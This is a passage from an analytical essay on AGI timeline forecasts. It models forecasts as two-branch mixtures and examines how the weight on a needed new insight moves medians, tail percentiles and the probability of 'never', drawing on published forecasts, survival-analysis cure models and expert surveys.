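The first answer is right if the idea could come at any time. It is less convincing if researchers have to make several discoveries in order, or if the idea will be useless until computers are much cheaper, because the early years are then unlikely and the probability density has to rise before it falls. A forecaster might also have a specific alternative route in mind, such as simulating a whole human brain, and a rough schedule for the technology it requires. A late peak requires some knowledge of this sort,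 because the forecaster has to think the idea is more likely to come in the 2050s, say, than in either the 2040s or the 2070s.

### The same forecast on another axis

In the last column of the table, the 50% forecast has two clear peaks, near 5 and 40 years, with a dip at around 15. Both branches are lognormal, so each is an exact bell curve on a logarithmic axis. Their centres are 2.08 apart (the natural logarithm of 40/5) and their standard deviations add up to 1.3, so the ratio of the distance to that sum is 1.6. With these weights and spreads, a ratio above roughly 1.2 is enough for two peaks. Even the 30% forecast has two peaks on the logarithmic axis.

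The change of axis multiplies the density at each date by t, which makes late dates look more important. It doesn't change the median or the probability that AGI arrives between any two dates. A bar chart can also make late dates look more important if its later bars cover more years. At a weight of 50%, the chance of arrival is 20% for 2032–2037, 12% for 2037–2047, 16% for 2047–2067 and 15% for 2067–2107. If these are drawn as four bars of equal width, the chart shows a dip and a recovery that the yearly density doesn't have.

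Ord's Forethought essay contains a similar case. He divides Kokotajlo's forecast for expert-level AI by American presidential term, giving 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. The next term has the largest share because it covers more time. When Ord published the essay in March 2026, the current term had less than three years left, so its probability was about 10% a year, against about 9% a year for the next one. The yearly curve therefore peaks in 2028, during the current term.

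The hazard rate in the 50% forecast falls to about 2.1% after 18 years, then rises again to about 2.3% after 37. So this forecast has one peak when plotted as a yearly density, but two when plotted as a hazard rate or on a logarithmic axis. A calendar axis suits someone planning a budget or a career, while a logarithmic axis better shows whether a forecaster is unsure between "a few years" and "several decades". The number of peaks on either axis is a poor guide to the number of branches.

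### What published curves look like

In 2023, Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI), Ajeya Cotra (of Open Philanthropy) and Ege Erdil (of the research group Epoch) each drew a curve for the year in which AI systems would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Habryka, in *AI Timelines*, gives their medians as 4, 13 and 40 years. The curves still overlap a good deal. Ord observes that all three have the same shape, an early peak with a long right tail, and differ mainly in how far they are stretched. He finds the same shape in the community forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus.

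Erdil's curve is the most useful one here because he explained how he arrived at it. In the written debate that Habryka organised, Erdil gave a 50% chance that he would look back in 30 years and decide that a model like Davidson's, which forecasts AI from growth in computing power, had captured most of what mattered. If such a model was right, he expected to agree roughly with Cotra. If it was importantly wrong, his timelines became much longer, because he saw no other clear path to AGI. He added that calling the second case "more uncertain" does not define a forecast for it, because one still has to choose a typical timescale, and he chose a long one. He divides the cases slightly differently from branches C and N, but his view plainly has two branches, and the resulting curve has one peak.

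Ethan Perez, an AI researcher, built an explicit two-branch forecast in 2020, in *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines*. He gave 25% to "prosaic" AGI, which would come from scaling and combining existing techniques, with a median of 2029. The other 75% went to AGI that needs several fundamental breakthroughs. Because breakthroughs are hard to predict, he spread 60% evenly over the years to 2100 and left the remaining 15% for later dates. The breakthrough case therefore adds about 0.8% to every year until 2100, and the forecast has a single peak, which comes from the prosaic case. After some feedback, Perez thought he could improve on the even spread, for example by making breakthroughs rarer over time as researchers used up the easier ideas. The breakthrough probability would then decline over the years, and the forecast would still have only one peak.

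Ord's own forecast is for transformative AI, which he defines loosely as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, about 12 years after he wrote, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. A single lognormal curve with the same median and lower end would reach its 90th percentile after 48 years, about half as long as Ord's. The running example, with its weight split evenly between the two branches, has a 10th percentile of 3 years, a median of 13 and a 90th percentile of 94, all close to the numbers Ord reports for his single-peaked curve.

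This doesn't mean that Ord puts w at 50%, because many other curves have the same percentiles. But he does describe something like a second branch in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), where he suggests that AGI may need further conceptual breakthroughs if scaling has not delivered extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s. So a single peak isn't evidence that a forecaster rejects the two-branch view. At most, it suggests that they don't both give branch N a high weight and have a fairly definite idea of when the missing insight will come.

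### One year for the whole curve

Ord's main complaint is about people who reduce such curves to one year. In Kokotajlo's curve, the only visible landmark is the peak, and Kokotajlo thinks AGI will probably come later than that. The median, four years away when Ord wrote, is a better summary, but it falls at an unremarkable point on the curve. Ord thinks almost everyone would take "four years" to mean something like three to five, when Kokotajlo's 80% range runs from about one year to more than 25. (The AI Futures Project authors have since moved their medians for this milestone about a year and a half earlier.)

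He also worries that once the named year passes, most people will feel entitled to complain that the event hasn't happened, and may dismiss everyone who mentioned it. He expects some of this in 2027, because many readers took the scenario *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction. Planning only for the most likely presidential term would mean ignoring a 65% chance that AI of this kind arrives in another term. His preferred short summary is "We don't know", but he insists that this doesn't justify assuming whichever date is convenient.

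His complaint is stronger in the two-branch case. In the running example at a weight of 50%, the median falls in 2040. AGI has a 95% chance of arriving by then if current methods are enough, and about a 5% chance if they are not. So the forecaster would consider her own headline date late in the first branch and early in the second.

One reader of the Forethought essay proposed giving three to five percentiles instead, such as the 25th, 50th and 75th. In the example, these would be 5, 13 and 44 years, which shows how wide the forecast is. But a forecaster who doesn't think in branches could give the same three numbers. One who does would tell readers more by stating the weight and median of each branch. Here, each branch has a weight of 50%, and the medians are 5 years and 44 years, counting the chance of "never".

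## Why can a modest change in the weight move the median by decades?

In the running example, raising the weight w from 10% to 30% delays the median by about a year and a half, while raising it from 40% to 60% delays it by 13 years. Both increases are twenty percentage points, and neither changes the dates within each branch. The second delay is longer because less probability lies near the median when w is between 40% and 60%.

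### How fast the median moves

The median m is the date at which the mixture reaches one half:

(1 − w)F_C(m) + wF_N(m) = 1/2.

If w rises a little, the left side drops below one half, because the slow branch now counts for more. The median then has to move later until the two sides are equal again. Differentiating with respect to w gives

F_N(m) − F_C(m) + f(m) × dm/dw = 0,

where f is the mixture's density, and therefore

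dm/dw = (F_C(m) − F_N(m))/f(m).

The numerator is how much the probability of arrival by the old median falls for each unit of weight the forecaster moves to branch N. The density in the denominator is the rate at which the cumulative probability rises over time, offsetting that fall.

Raising the weight w from 10% to 11% takes 0.55 percentage points off the chance that AGI arrives by the old median. The probability density there is 10.9% a year, so the median moves later by only 0.05 years, or less than three weeks. Raising w from 50% to 51% takes off 0.9 points, but the density is only 1.2% a year, so the median moves by almost nine months. This shift is much larger mainly because less probability lies near the median. The density is about a ninth of what it was at 10%, while the reduction in the chance of arrival has less than doubled.

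Economists use the same formula. In *Unconditional Quantile Regressions*, Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux (2009) ask how wages would change if a larger share of workers belonged to a union. Each extra percentage point of membership changes the average wage by one hundredth of the difference between the union and non-union averages. They point out that the change in the median wage generally can't be calculated the same way from the difference between the two groups' medians.

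In the running example, the branch medians are 5 and 44 years, so the overall median moves by an average of 0.39 years per percentage point of w across the range from 0% to 100%. At particular weights, the change per point varies from about 0.04 years to almost 0.9.

### From one branch to the other

If the branches are far apart, the median can be read off one of them. When w is below one half, the median comes so early that branch N has contributed almost nothing. Setting F_N(m) to zero gives

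F_C(m) = 1/(2(1 − w)).

At a weight of 40%, for example, the median of the mixture is roughly the 83rd percentile of branch C. When w is above one half, the median comes so late that AGI would almost certainly have arrived already if current methods were enough. Setting F_C(m) to 1 gives

F_N(m) = (w − 1/2)/w,

so at a weight of 60% the median is roughly the 17th percentile of branch N.

The exact medians are:

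| Weight w | Median wait | Date | Density at the median, per year | Delay from one more point of w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.4 years | mid-2032 | 10.9% | 0.05 years |
| 20% | 6.0 years | early 2033 | 8.4% | 0.07 years |
| 30% | 7.0 years | start of 2034 | 5.8% | 0.12 years |
| 40% | 8.7 years | late 2035 | 3.2% | 0.26 years |
| 50% | 13.3 years | early 2040 | 1.2% | 0.73 years |
| 60% | 21.7 years | late 2048 | 1.0% | 0.80 years |
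| 70% | 28.7 years | late 2055 | 1.1% | 0.63 years |
| 80% | 34.5 years | mid-2061 | 1.2% | 0.54 years |

The approximations are good at 40%, where they give 8.9 years, and at 60%, where they give 21.4. They are useless at 50%, because one gives the very end of branch C and the other the very beginning of branch N. *Quantile of a Mixture* (Bernard and Vanduffel, 2014) gives an exact rule, derived to bound the losses of risky portfolios. For continuous curves like these, the rule is to find the date whose percentiles in the two branches have a weighted average of 50%. At equal weights, that date is in early 2040, which is the 95th percentile of branch C and the 5th percentile of branch N.

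The median crosses from one branch to the other near w = 50% because branch C holds a share 1 − w of the total probability. While that share is well over one half, branch C can bring the total to 50% almost by itself, so the median lies among its dates. Once the share is under one half, branch C runs out before the total gets there, and branch N has to supply the rest. (The 90th percentile makes the same crossing much sooner, at a weight of about 10%.)

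How abruptly the median moves from one branch to the other depends on how much probability lies between them. Suppose a forecaster spreads branch C evenly over 2032 to 2038 and branch N evenly over 2060 to 2080, with no probability in between. With w at 49%, her median is in late 2037, and with w at 51%, it is in 2060. With w at exactly 50%, her cumulative probability stays at 50% for the 22 years from 2038 to 2060. Every date in that period is then a median, although under Bernard and Vanduffel's definition the median would be the earliest.

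The running example has no such empty period. Its density stays at around 1% a year between the branches, so the median moves through those years quickly but doesn't jump. The median also hardly slows down afterwards. Raising w from 60% to 80% adds another 13 years to it, because branch N is so spread out that its density is low everywhere. For these branches, the median is better described as stable while w is below about 40% and unstable above that.

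The median's stability below one half means that branch C alone puts a ceiling on it. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) includes a similar result for bad data, a bound on how far a sample's median can be from the truth if a share ε of the observations could be almost anything. While ε is below one fifth, the error grows at most in proportion to ε, apart from ordinary sampling error. Between one fifth and one half, the bound grows with the square root of log(e/(1 − 2ε)), which rises slowly over most of that range and then without limit as ε approaches one half.

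Branch N can be treated as the bad data, and in the worst case AGI never arrives if it needs a new insight. With the running example's branch C, the median would then be 8.9 years at a weight of 40%, 11 years at 45% and 17 years at 49%. At 50% there would be no median. So a forecaster who accepts this branch C and gives a median of 2050 must set w to nearly 50% or more, no matter how pessimistic she is about branch N.

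That agrees with the Astral Codex Ten essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which looks back at Ajeya Cotra's well-known forecast centred on the 2050s. According to the essay, the dates under discussion now range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and later dates come mainly from people who expect the current paradigm to fail.

### Is it really decades?

In the running example, changing w by twenty points moves the median by at most 15 to 16 years, which is more than one decade but less than two. That largest shift occurs when w goes from about 50% to about 70%. Raising w from 40% to 60% moves the median by 13 years. It lowers the chance of arrival by the old median, in late 2035, from 50% to 34%. The chance then rises by about 1.3 points a year until it regains the 16 points and reaches 50% again.

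*Segmenting Time Series via Self-Normalization* (2021), a paper about finding breaks in data over time, contains the general formula for large changes like this. Let m_C be the median of branch C alone. Then

m − m_C = w × (1/2 − F_N(m_C))/f(t*),

where t* is some date between m_C and m. The same reasoning works from any starting weight. It shows that the size of the move depends on how much probability the forecast puts in the years the median has to cross, and much of that comes from branch N.

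The models of branch N from earlier can therefore give very different answers, even with the same branch C:

| Branch N | Median of branch N | Mixture median, w = 40% | Mixture median, w = 60% | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, with 80 years in place of 40 | 88 years | 8.9 years | 42.7 years | 34 years |
| Running example | 44 years | 8.7 years | 21.7 years | 13 years |
| Four steps averaging 10 years each | 37 years | 8.8 years | 21.5 years | 13 years |
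| Constant hazard of 2% a year | 35 years | 7.4 years | 12.1 years | 4.7 years |
| Lindy's law, a = 16 | 16 years | 6.3 years | 7.7 years | 1.4 years |
| Lindy's law, a = 9 | 9 years | 5.6 years | 6.2 years | 0.6 years |

The four-step model and the constant hazard give branch N almost the same median, but the forecast's median shifts nearly three times as far with four steps because branch N then adds very little probability in the first decade. Under a constant hazard, branch N adds almost 2% a year from the start, which soon offsets the probability lost when the weight changed. Branch N's median is therefore a poor guide to how sensitive the forecast is to the weight, though it is the only figure about the branch that most people would think to give.

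The effect almost disappears if we use Lindy's law to date branch N, starting from the transformer. Going from complete confidence in current methods to complete confidence that they will fail would then move the median only from 5 years to 9. This arithmetic underlies Alexander's argument on Astral Codex Ten that AGI could be close even if it needs a new paradigm. A high w produces a late median only if branch N is itself late, which needs a separate argument.

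For a modest change in the weight to move the median by decades, branch N has to be later than in the running example. If only the median wait in the cases where the idea eventually comes is changed, that wait has to be about 54 years instead of 40 for a move from 40% to 60% to shift the overall median by twenty years. For a move from 45% to 55% to do the same, it has to be about 75 years. These waits are long even compared with the forecasts of people who expect AGI to take a long time. Benson-Tilsen's median of around 2075 is 48 years after January 2027, and a branch N with that median and the example's spread would give a shift of about 15 years.

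A modest change in the weight can therefore move the median by decades only for a forecaster whose weight is near or above one half, who expects the missing idea to take a very long time, and who thinks it unlikely to come in the next couple of decades. A forecaster who raises her weight from 10% to 20% moves her median by seven months in the running example, and because of the ceiling from branch C, it could not move much further even if she thought the missing idea would never come.

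According to *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, an essay about what developers could build with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times more computing power, the most important crux about timelines is whether more computing power alone would be enough. For the median, that is true only in some cases. Two people who both put w below 30% and agree on the dates in branch C would do better to examine those dates, since settling their disagreement about w would change their medians by two years at most. Two people who accept something like Lindy's law can nearly ignore w. But if one person puts w below 50% and the other above it, and both expect a long wait for the insight, w matters more than almost anything else they could discuss.

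Even then, the rest of the forecast changes less than the median suggests. If w changes by twenty points, the probability that AGI arrives by any given date changes by at most twenty points. In the running example, raising w from 40% to 60% lowers the chance of AGI by January 2037 from 53% to 36%, and the chance by January 2067 from 78% to 67%. Someone who hears only that the median has moved from 2035 to 2048 will probably think the forecaster's view changed much more than it did.

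### Forecasters whose medians have moved

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Demski says he wanted to debate Benson-Tilsen because his own timelines had depended heavily on whom he had talked to most recently. His median time to superintelligence would be decades after he talked to Benson-Tilsen or another researcher, Sam Eisenstat, but less than ten years after he talked to Kokotajlo or Samuel Buteau. He adds that his timelines had shortened on average over the years.

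A person near the unstable part of the curve would behave like this. Demski says that his timelines are split into roughly two scenarios. In the shorter one, today's models are like the first aeroplanes, and their faults are what one should expect from a new technology that still needs time. The longer one takes seriously a point of Benson-Tilsen's, that fluent conversation turned out to need less general intelligence than people had assumed. In 2016, Demski privately put the chance that deep learning could be the right paradigm for AGI at 50%, because he couldn't decide beyond a coin flip. (He later concluded from his own surprise at language models that he had really believed in it less than that.)

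His forecast also has the low density that makes a median unstable, because he expects the yearly chance of AGI arriving to drop sharply after 2030. He doesn't say how low it would go. If it were 1 percentage point a year, someone who gave 60% to arrival by 2030, as he did in the debate, would have a median before 2030. At 45% by 2030 the median would be 2035, and at 30% it would be 2050. A persuasive argument could plausibly change someone's estimate by 15 points in an afternoon.

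Still, this example is only an illustration, because Demski doesn't report what weight he had in mind after each conversation. An evening with Kokotajlo might also have changed his dates for the short scenario or made him think that a missing idea would come sooner, and either change would have moved the median.

In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, reviews his own past forecasts and Kokotajlo's. In 2018, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, and by early 2020 he had raised it to 40%. Lifland guesses that these forecasts correspond to medians of about 2070 and 2050, so a rise of ten percentage points in the probability by 2040 may have brought the median forward by about twenty years.

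Most of the twenty-year shift comes from how slowly the probability rises. It goes from 30% in 2040 to 50% in 2070, an average of two thirds of a point a year, and at that rate adding ten points at every date moves the median 15 years earlier. But Kokotajlo didn't state either median at the time, so the size of the shift depends partly on how Lifland filled in the curve. The figures also don't show whether Kokotajlo had changed his mind about the need for new ideas or about the dates.

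A median can be much easier to move in one direction than in the other, as Lifland's 2021 forecast shows. He gave transformative AI a bit more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. His probability therefore rose by roughly 1.7 percentage points a year before the median and 0.4 points a year after it. Adding ten points at every date would have moved his median six years earlier, to 2054, while subtracting ten would have moved it 24 years later, to 2084.

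In fact, he moved towards earlier dates. By July 2022, after he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, his forecast was about 20% by 2036, with a median of around 2050. His median for AGI was 2038 in January 2024 and 2035 by the middle of that year. He no longer remembers exactly why he made the second change, but thinks it was at least partly because he was spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines.

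His median has stayed between 2031 and 2035 since then, and Kokotajlo's stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030 from late 2020 to January 2026. Both men revised their forecasts often in those years, usually by one to three years at a time. The formula predicts such small moves once the median is in the early, dense part of the curve, but the two men build their models together, so their forecasts are hardly independent evidence.

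## How much probability falls after 2100 or on "never"?

In the running example, raising w from 10% to 20% delays the forecaster's median by only seven months, but it doubles her probability that AGI doesn't arrive this century, from 2.8% to 5.5%, and delays her 90th percentile by 25 years.

### The mass after 2100

By the mixture formula, the probability of no AGI before 2100 is

(1 − w)S_C + wS_N,

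with both survival functions taken at the start of 2100, 73 years after the forecast. If current methods are enough, the chance of still having no AGI by then is about 4 in a million. If they are not, it is 27.5%, of which 10 points are "never" and 17.5 points are later dates. The post-2100 mass is therefore very nearly 0.275w, or 8.3% at a weight of 30%.

Bayes' rule gives branch N's share of this mass:

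wS_N / [(1 − w)S_C + wS_N].

If a forecaster gives a 10% probability that AGI needs a new paradigm, that scenario accounts for 99.99% of the probability that AGI arrives after 2100 or never. So if AGI still hasn't arrived in 2100, the forecaster should be practically certain that it needed a new paradigm.

Nobody should be that sure. The certainty comes from branch C's very thin tail, which doesn't allow for the possibility that current methods would have worked but something stopped people from using them. The next table keeps branch C's median at about 5 years and changes only the tail.

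| Branch C | No AGI before 2100 in branch C | Post-2100 mass, w = 10% | Share from N | Post-2100 mass, w = 30% | Share from N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.0004% | 2.8% | 99.99% | 8.3% | over 99.99% |
| Log standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 0.6 | 1.3% | 3.9% | 71% | 9.2% | 90% |
| 5% chance of a permanent halt | 5% | 7.3% | 38% | 11.8% | 70% |

Branch N supplies less than half of the probability after 2100 or on "never" once S_C exceeds wS_N/(1 − w), which is 3.1% when w is 10% and 11.8% when w is 30%. So for a forecaster with a low w, a small chance that a war or a law permanently ends AI development can add as much to that probability as all of branch N.

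The shape of branch N matters too, and its median is again a poor guide. These are the models from earlier, with the original branch C:

| Branch N | Median of branch N | No AGI before 2100 in branch N | Post-2100 mass, w = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps averaging 10 years each | 37 years | 7% | 2.0% |
| Lindy's law, a = 9 | 9 years | 11% | 3.3% |
| Lindy's law, a = 16 | 16 years | 18% | 5.4% |
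| Constant hazard of 2% a year | 35 years | 23% | 7.0% |
| Running example | 44 years | 27.5% | 8.3% |
| Davidson's rule, calendar years, first trial 1 in 300 | 370 years | 84% | 25% |

The four-step model's median is four times as far away as the median under Lindy's law counted from the transformer, yet the four-step model leaves less probability after 2100. This is because a sum of several waits is rarely much longer than its average, while under Lindy's law the chance of a very long wait shrinks slowly.

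Since S_N can't be more than 1, the probability of no AGI by 2100 also sets a minimum for w. If a forecaster puts 20% on no AGI this century and thinks hardly any of that comes from branch C, her w must be at least about 20%, and much higher if she thinks someone will probably find the missing idea before 2100.

### What the 90th percentile gives away

Few forecasters publish a post-2100 mass, but many give a 90th percentile. In the running example it depends on the weight as follows:

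| Weight w | 90th percentile | After 2100, including "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | late 2037 | almost 0% |
| 5% | start of 2040 | 1.4% |
| 10% | late 2045 | 2.8% |
| 15% | early 2059 | 4.1% |
| 20% | early 2071 | 5.5% |
| 30% | late 2089 | 8.3% |
| 50% | early 2121 | 13.8% |

Raising w from 0% to 30% moves the median by two years and the 90th percentile by 52. Once w is above about 10%, branch N largely determines the 90th percentile, which falls roughly when S_N, the probability in that branch that AGI has not yet arrived, drops to 0.1/w. When w is 20%, 0.1/w is one half, so the 90th percentile of the whole forecast is roughly the median of branch N.

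The formula for the speed of the median works for any percentile q:

dq/dw = (F_C(q) − F_N(q))/f(q).

When the weight w is 10%, raising it by one percentage point delays the 90th percentile by two years and the median by less than three weeks. Two people with medians of mid-2032 and early 2033 will probably think they agree, although one may give a missing insight twice the probability that the other does.

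The 90th percentile can also mislead, because a wide branch C can produce nearly the same value as a forecast with two branches. Someone who puts w at zero and gives branch C a log standard deviation of 1.2 has a median of 5 years and a 90th percentile in 2050. Someone who keeps the original branch C and puts w at 12% has the same median and 90th percentile to within about half a year. The two forecasts differ mostly about the near future: the one with the wide branch C gives AGI a 22% chance of arriving by January 2029, and the one with two branches gives it 6%. Publishing the 10th percentile alongside the 90th would distinguish them.

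### "Never" as a cure rate

Medical statisticians have a model for events that may never happen. After treatment, some cancer patients relapse and others never do, however long their doctors follow them. *Mixture cure models*, which Boag and then Berkson and Gage introduced around 1950, give every patient who never relapses a relapse time of infinity. Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, write the share of patients still free of relapse at time t as

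S(t) = π + (1 − π)S_u(t),

where π is the share who are cured and S_u is the survival function of those who are not.

Branch N has the same form. Let n be the probability that AGI never arrives if it needs a new insight, and let S_E be the survival function for the cases in which it does eventually arrive. Then

S_N(t) = n + (1 − n)S_E(t).

If branch C always leads to AGI eventually, the overall probability that AGI never arrives is wn. In the running example n is 10%, so at a weight of 30% this probability is 3%. The cumulative probability of AGI then approaches 97% without reaching it.

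The forecast therefore has no date for percentiles above 1 − wn. It has no 90th percentile once wn reaches 10%, as it does when w is 30% and n is one third, and no median once wn reaches 50%. A forecaster with w at 70% and n at 75% has no median date for AGI, even though she gives it a 30% chance of arriving soon.

The mean wait is infinite whenever wn is above zero. If "never" is replaced with some very late date, the mean depends almost entirely on the date chosen. At a weight of 30%, the running example has a mean wait of 48 years if "never" counts as 1,000 years and 318 years if it counts as 10,000. Leaving out the "never" cases gives a mean of 18.5 years, which applies only if AGI arrives but is easy to mistake for the overall forecast.

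In the formula above, n is a separate number that the forecaster can set as she likes. Putter and Andersen describe another kind of cure model, based on the growth of cancer cells, that links the chance of "never" to the dates. A patient relapses when the first surviving cancer cell grows into a tumour, and is cured if no such cell survived. For AGI, the surviving cells would be workable routes to the missing insight. Suppose that their number is random, following a Poisson distribution with mean θ, and that each route independently has a probability Q(t) of succeeding by time t. Then

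S(t) = e^(−θQ(t)),

and the probability of "never" is e^(−θ). A value of 10% corresponds to an average of 2.3 workable routes. With an average of one route, "never" rises to 37%. The median also moves later, from the 30th percentile of a single route's dates to the 69th, because fewer routes mean fewer chances of an early success. On this model, someone who becomes more pessimistic about whether the insight exists should also expect it later if it does.

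### "Never" or very late

No record of the past can settle the value of n. Yuen and Musta (2026) explain in *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction* that, in a medical study, a cured patient looks exactly like one who will relapse later. Statisticians look for a plateau, a long final stretch of the survival curve with hardly any relapses, and take its height as the share of patients cured. This works only if almost all the relapses that will ever happen have already happened.

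Yuen and Musta suggest counting a study's follow-up as long enough if an uncured patient has, for example, less than a 1% chance of relapsing after the study ends. Their test requires assuming that relapses don't become more frequent late on, and the user has to name a time after which a relapse is almost impossible. Doctors can choose that time from experience with earlier patients, but nobody has comparable experience with AGI. In the running example's branch N, 99% of the eventual arrivals come within 204 years, so the follow-up would be long enough in about 2231. Under Lindy's law with a = 16, reaching 99% would take 1,584 years.

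A survival curve can also plateau when no one has been cured. Putter and Andersen simulated 5,000 patients, none of whom were cured, and followed each for between 2 and 3 units of time. The survival curves flattened out at around 55%. Standard tests indicated that the plateau was real and the follow-up long enough, and a cure model estimated that 54% to 56% of the patients were cured. The curves flattened because the simulated risk of relapse rose and fell in waves, and the study happened to end when it was close to zero. When Putter and Andersen extended the follow-up to between 6 and 7 units, the curves flattened again at about 25%, and the tests again supported both the plateau and the length of the follow-up.

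The waves are contrived, but some people expect a similar pattern in AI. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts and professional forecasters about "digital minds", computer systems capable of subjective experience. One view among the answers was that researchers will soon overcome many of the barriers to creating digital minds, but that the rest will probably hold for another 15 to 25 years. Most of those would then fall within 50 years from now. If AGI followed that path, an observer in 2045 would see a plateau and might reasonably conclude that AGI was never coming.

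A medical study at least has thousands of patients, whereas there is only one history of AI. Suppose a second forecaster removes "never" from branch N and uses a lognormal wait with a median of 44 years and a log standard deviation of 0.83. For the next hundred years, her branch N stays within three percentage points of the original, and at a weight of 30%, the two overall forecasts differ by less than one point. The original forecast includes a 3% chance that AGI never arrives and hers includes none, but events before 2127 could do little to show which is right. The value of n therefore has to come from arguments about what could prevent AGI.

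### What could stop AGI for good

Putter and Andersen object to cure models mainly because people who never relapse usually die of something else. They looked at 1,406 leukaemia patients after bone marrow transplants, of whom 154 relapsed and 343 died in remission. A cure model that ignored these deaths put the chance of cure at 84% for younger patients and 87% for those over 30, which made age look slightly protective. But the older patients were dying in remission at about twice the rate of the younger ones. Putter and Andersen recommend modelling relapses and deaths together, as *competing risks*.

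For AGI, the competing risks are events that would permanently stop people from building it. Suppose that such an event has a chance of 1 in 500 each year. In the running example's branch C, it comes before AGI with a probability of 1.2%. In branch N, even if the missing idea certainly exists, the probability is 9.4%, simply because the wait is so much longer. The example's 10% for "never" could therefore consist almost wholly of wars and bans, with no doubt at all that AGI is technically possible. Once branch C can end in "never" too, the total is

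(1 − w)n_C + wn_N,

where n_C and n_N are the probabilities of "never" in the two branches.

Caviola and Saad's survey separates impossibility from other reasons digital minds might never be created. On average, participants gave an 86.4% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 70.7% chance that one will ever be created and a 62.6% chance that this will happen by 2100. The remaining 37.4% consists of 13.6 points for digital minds being impossible, 15.7 points for their being possible but never created, and 8.1 points for the first one being created after 2100. Impossibility therefore accounts for less than half of the 29.3% probability of "never".

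These proportions don't carry over to AGI. Many doubts about digital minds concern whether a computer can have experiences, for example because experience might require living tissue. AGI in the RAND sense only has to do the work, and human brains show that a physical system can. It could therefore only be impossible for practical reasons, such as people being unable to find a necessary idea or afford to build the machine. Caviola and Saad also acknowledge that the sample probably contained too many people who take digital minds seriously.

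In their comments on timing, participants mentioned a catastrophe far more often than any other barrier. Caviola and Saad point out that the cumulative risk of a catastrophe grows with time, so it should lower the probabilities for late dates more than those for early ones. Human extinction would mean that AGI never arrives, while a collapse from which science recovers would only delay it and so add to the probability of a late date.

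A ban on developing AGI is permanent only if no government ever repeals it and no country ever ignores it. If a worldwide ban began today and had a 1% chance of breaking down each year, it would have a 48% chance of still being in force in 2100. Such a ban would add a lot to the probability that AGI arrives after 2100 but nothing to the probability of "never", because it would eventually fail. Forecasters often leave bans out. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives dates that assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is the right choice for a legislator who is deciding whether to impose a ban, since a forecast that already includes her decision is of little use to her, but someone saving for retirement needs a forecast that includes the chance of a ban.

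Loss of interest is more plausible for digital minds than for AGI. Some participants thought that people might choose not to create digital minds to avoid having obligations to them, or that a superintelligent AI might have no reason to make any. AGI would be worth a great deal of money to its builder, so indifference to it seems unlikely to last. People might lose interest in AGI if a collection of narrower systems already did all the valuable work, but many would then call the collection AGI.

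### Surveys with a box for "never"

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013 that asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. For each probability, respondents could choose a year up to 5000 or "never". Of 170 responses, 2 (1.2%) were "never" for the 10% date, 7 (4.1%) for the 50% date and 28 (16.5%) for the 90% date.

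A tick beside the 90% date means that the respondent's cumulative probability never reaches 90%, so about one in six put at least 10% on "never". Only the 4.1% put at least 50% on it. The question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so these answers should mostly exclude catastrophes.

Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. The median 90% date of 2075 therefore covers only people who gave such a date, and including the others would have made it later. The mean 90% date was 2183. Counting each "never" as the year 5000 would have raised it to about 2650.

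Some respondents seem to have ticked boxes without much care. When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most, 17.8% (about 30 people) answered that no method would ever contribute, but at least 23 of them then named a year by which the machines would have a 50% chance of existing. Nearly a third of respondents (32.5%) thought a currently unknown method might be among the main contributors, which is close to the idea behind branch N. Yet Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave.

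Müller and Bostrom also published results from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary, where the share of "never" answers was much larger. Asked when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence, 41% of 123 participants answered "never". But only 21% thought we would never understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought, and 14% thought the same about its architecture. Simulating every aspect of human intelligence is a far stricter standard than doing most jobs, so the fall from 41% to 4.1% a few years later isn't good evidence that opinion changed.

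Leaving out a "never" option can also distort the dates people give. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers about when an AI system would have subjective experience. Some were asked how likely this was by given years, and their median answer for 2100 was 70%. Others were asked for the year when the chance would reach a given level. They could not answer "never", and their median year for a 90% chance was also 2100. Separately, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would never have subjective experience, so about half of them had no year to give for a 90% chance. Dreksler and colleagues suggest that the missing option may have made the dates earlier.

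### An 80% chance before 2100

The most useful recent figures for AGI come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others who answer forecasting questions every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

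The panellists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it does. The median expert gave 80%, and the conditional dates were 2039 (25th percentile), 2050 (median) and 2065 (75th percentile). Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments, also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

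One of the article's headings presents 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI. But 2050 is the median only in the 80% of cases where the panel agrees in time. Let G(t) be the conditional probability of agreement by time t. The unconditional probability is then

F(t) = 0.8 × G(t),

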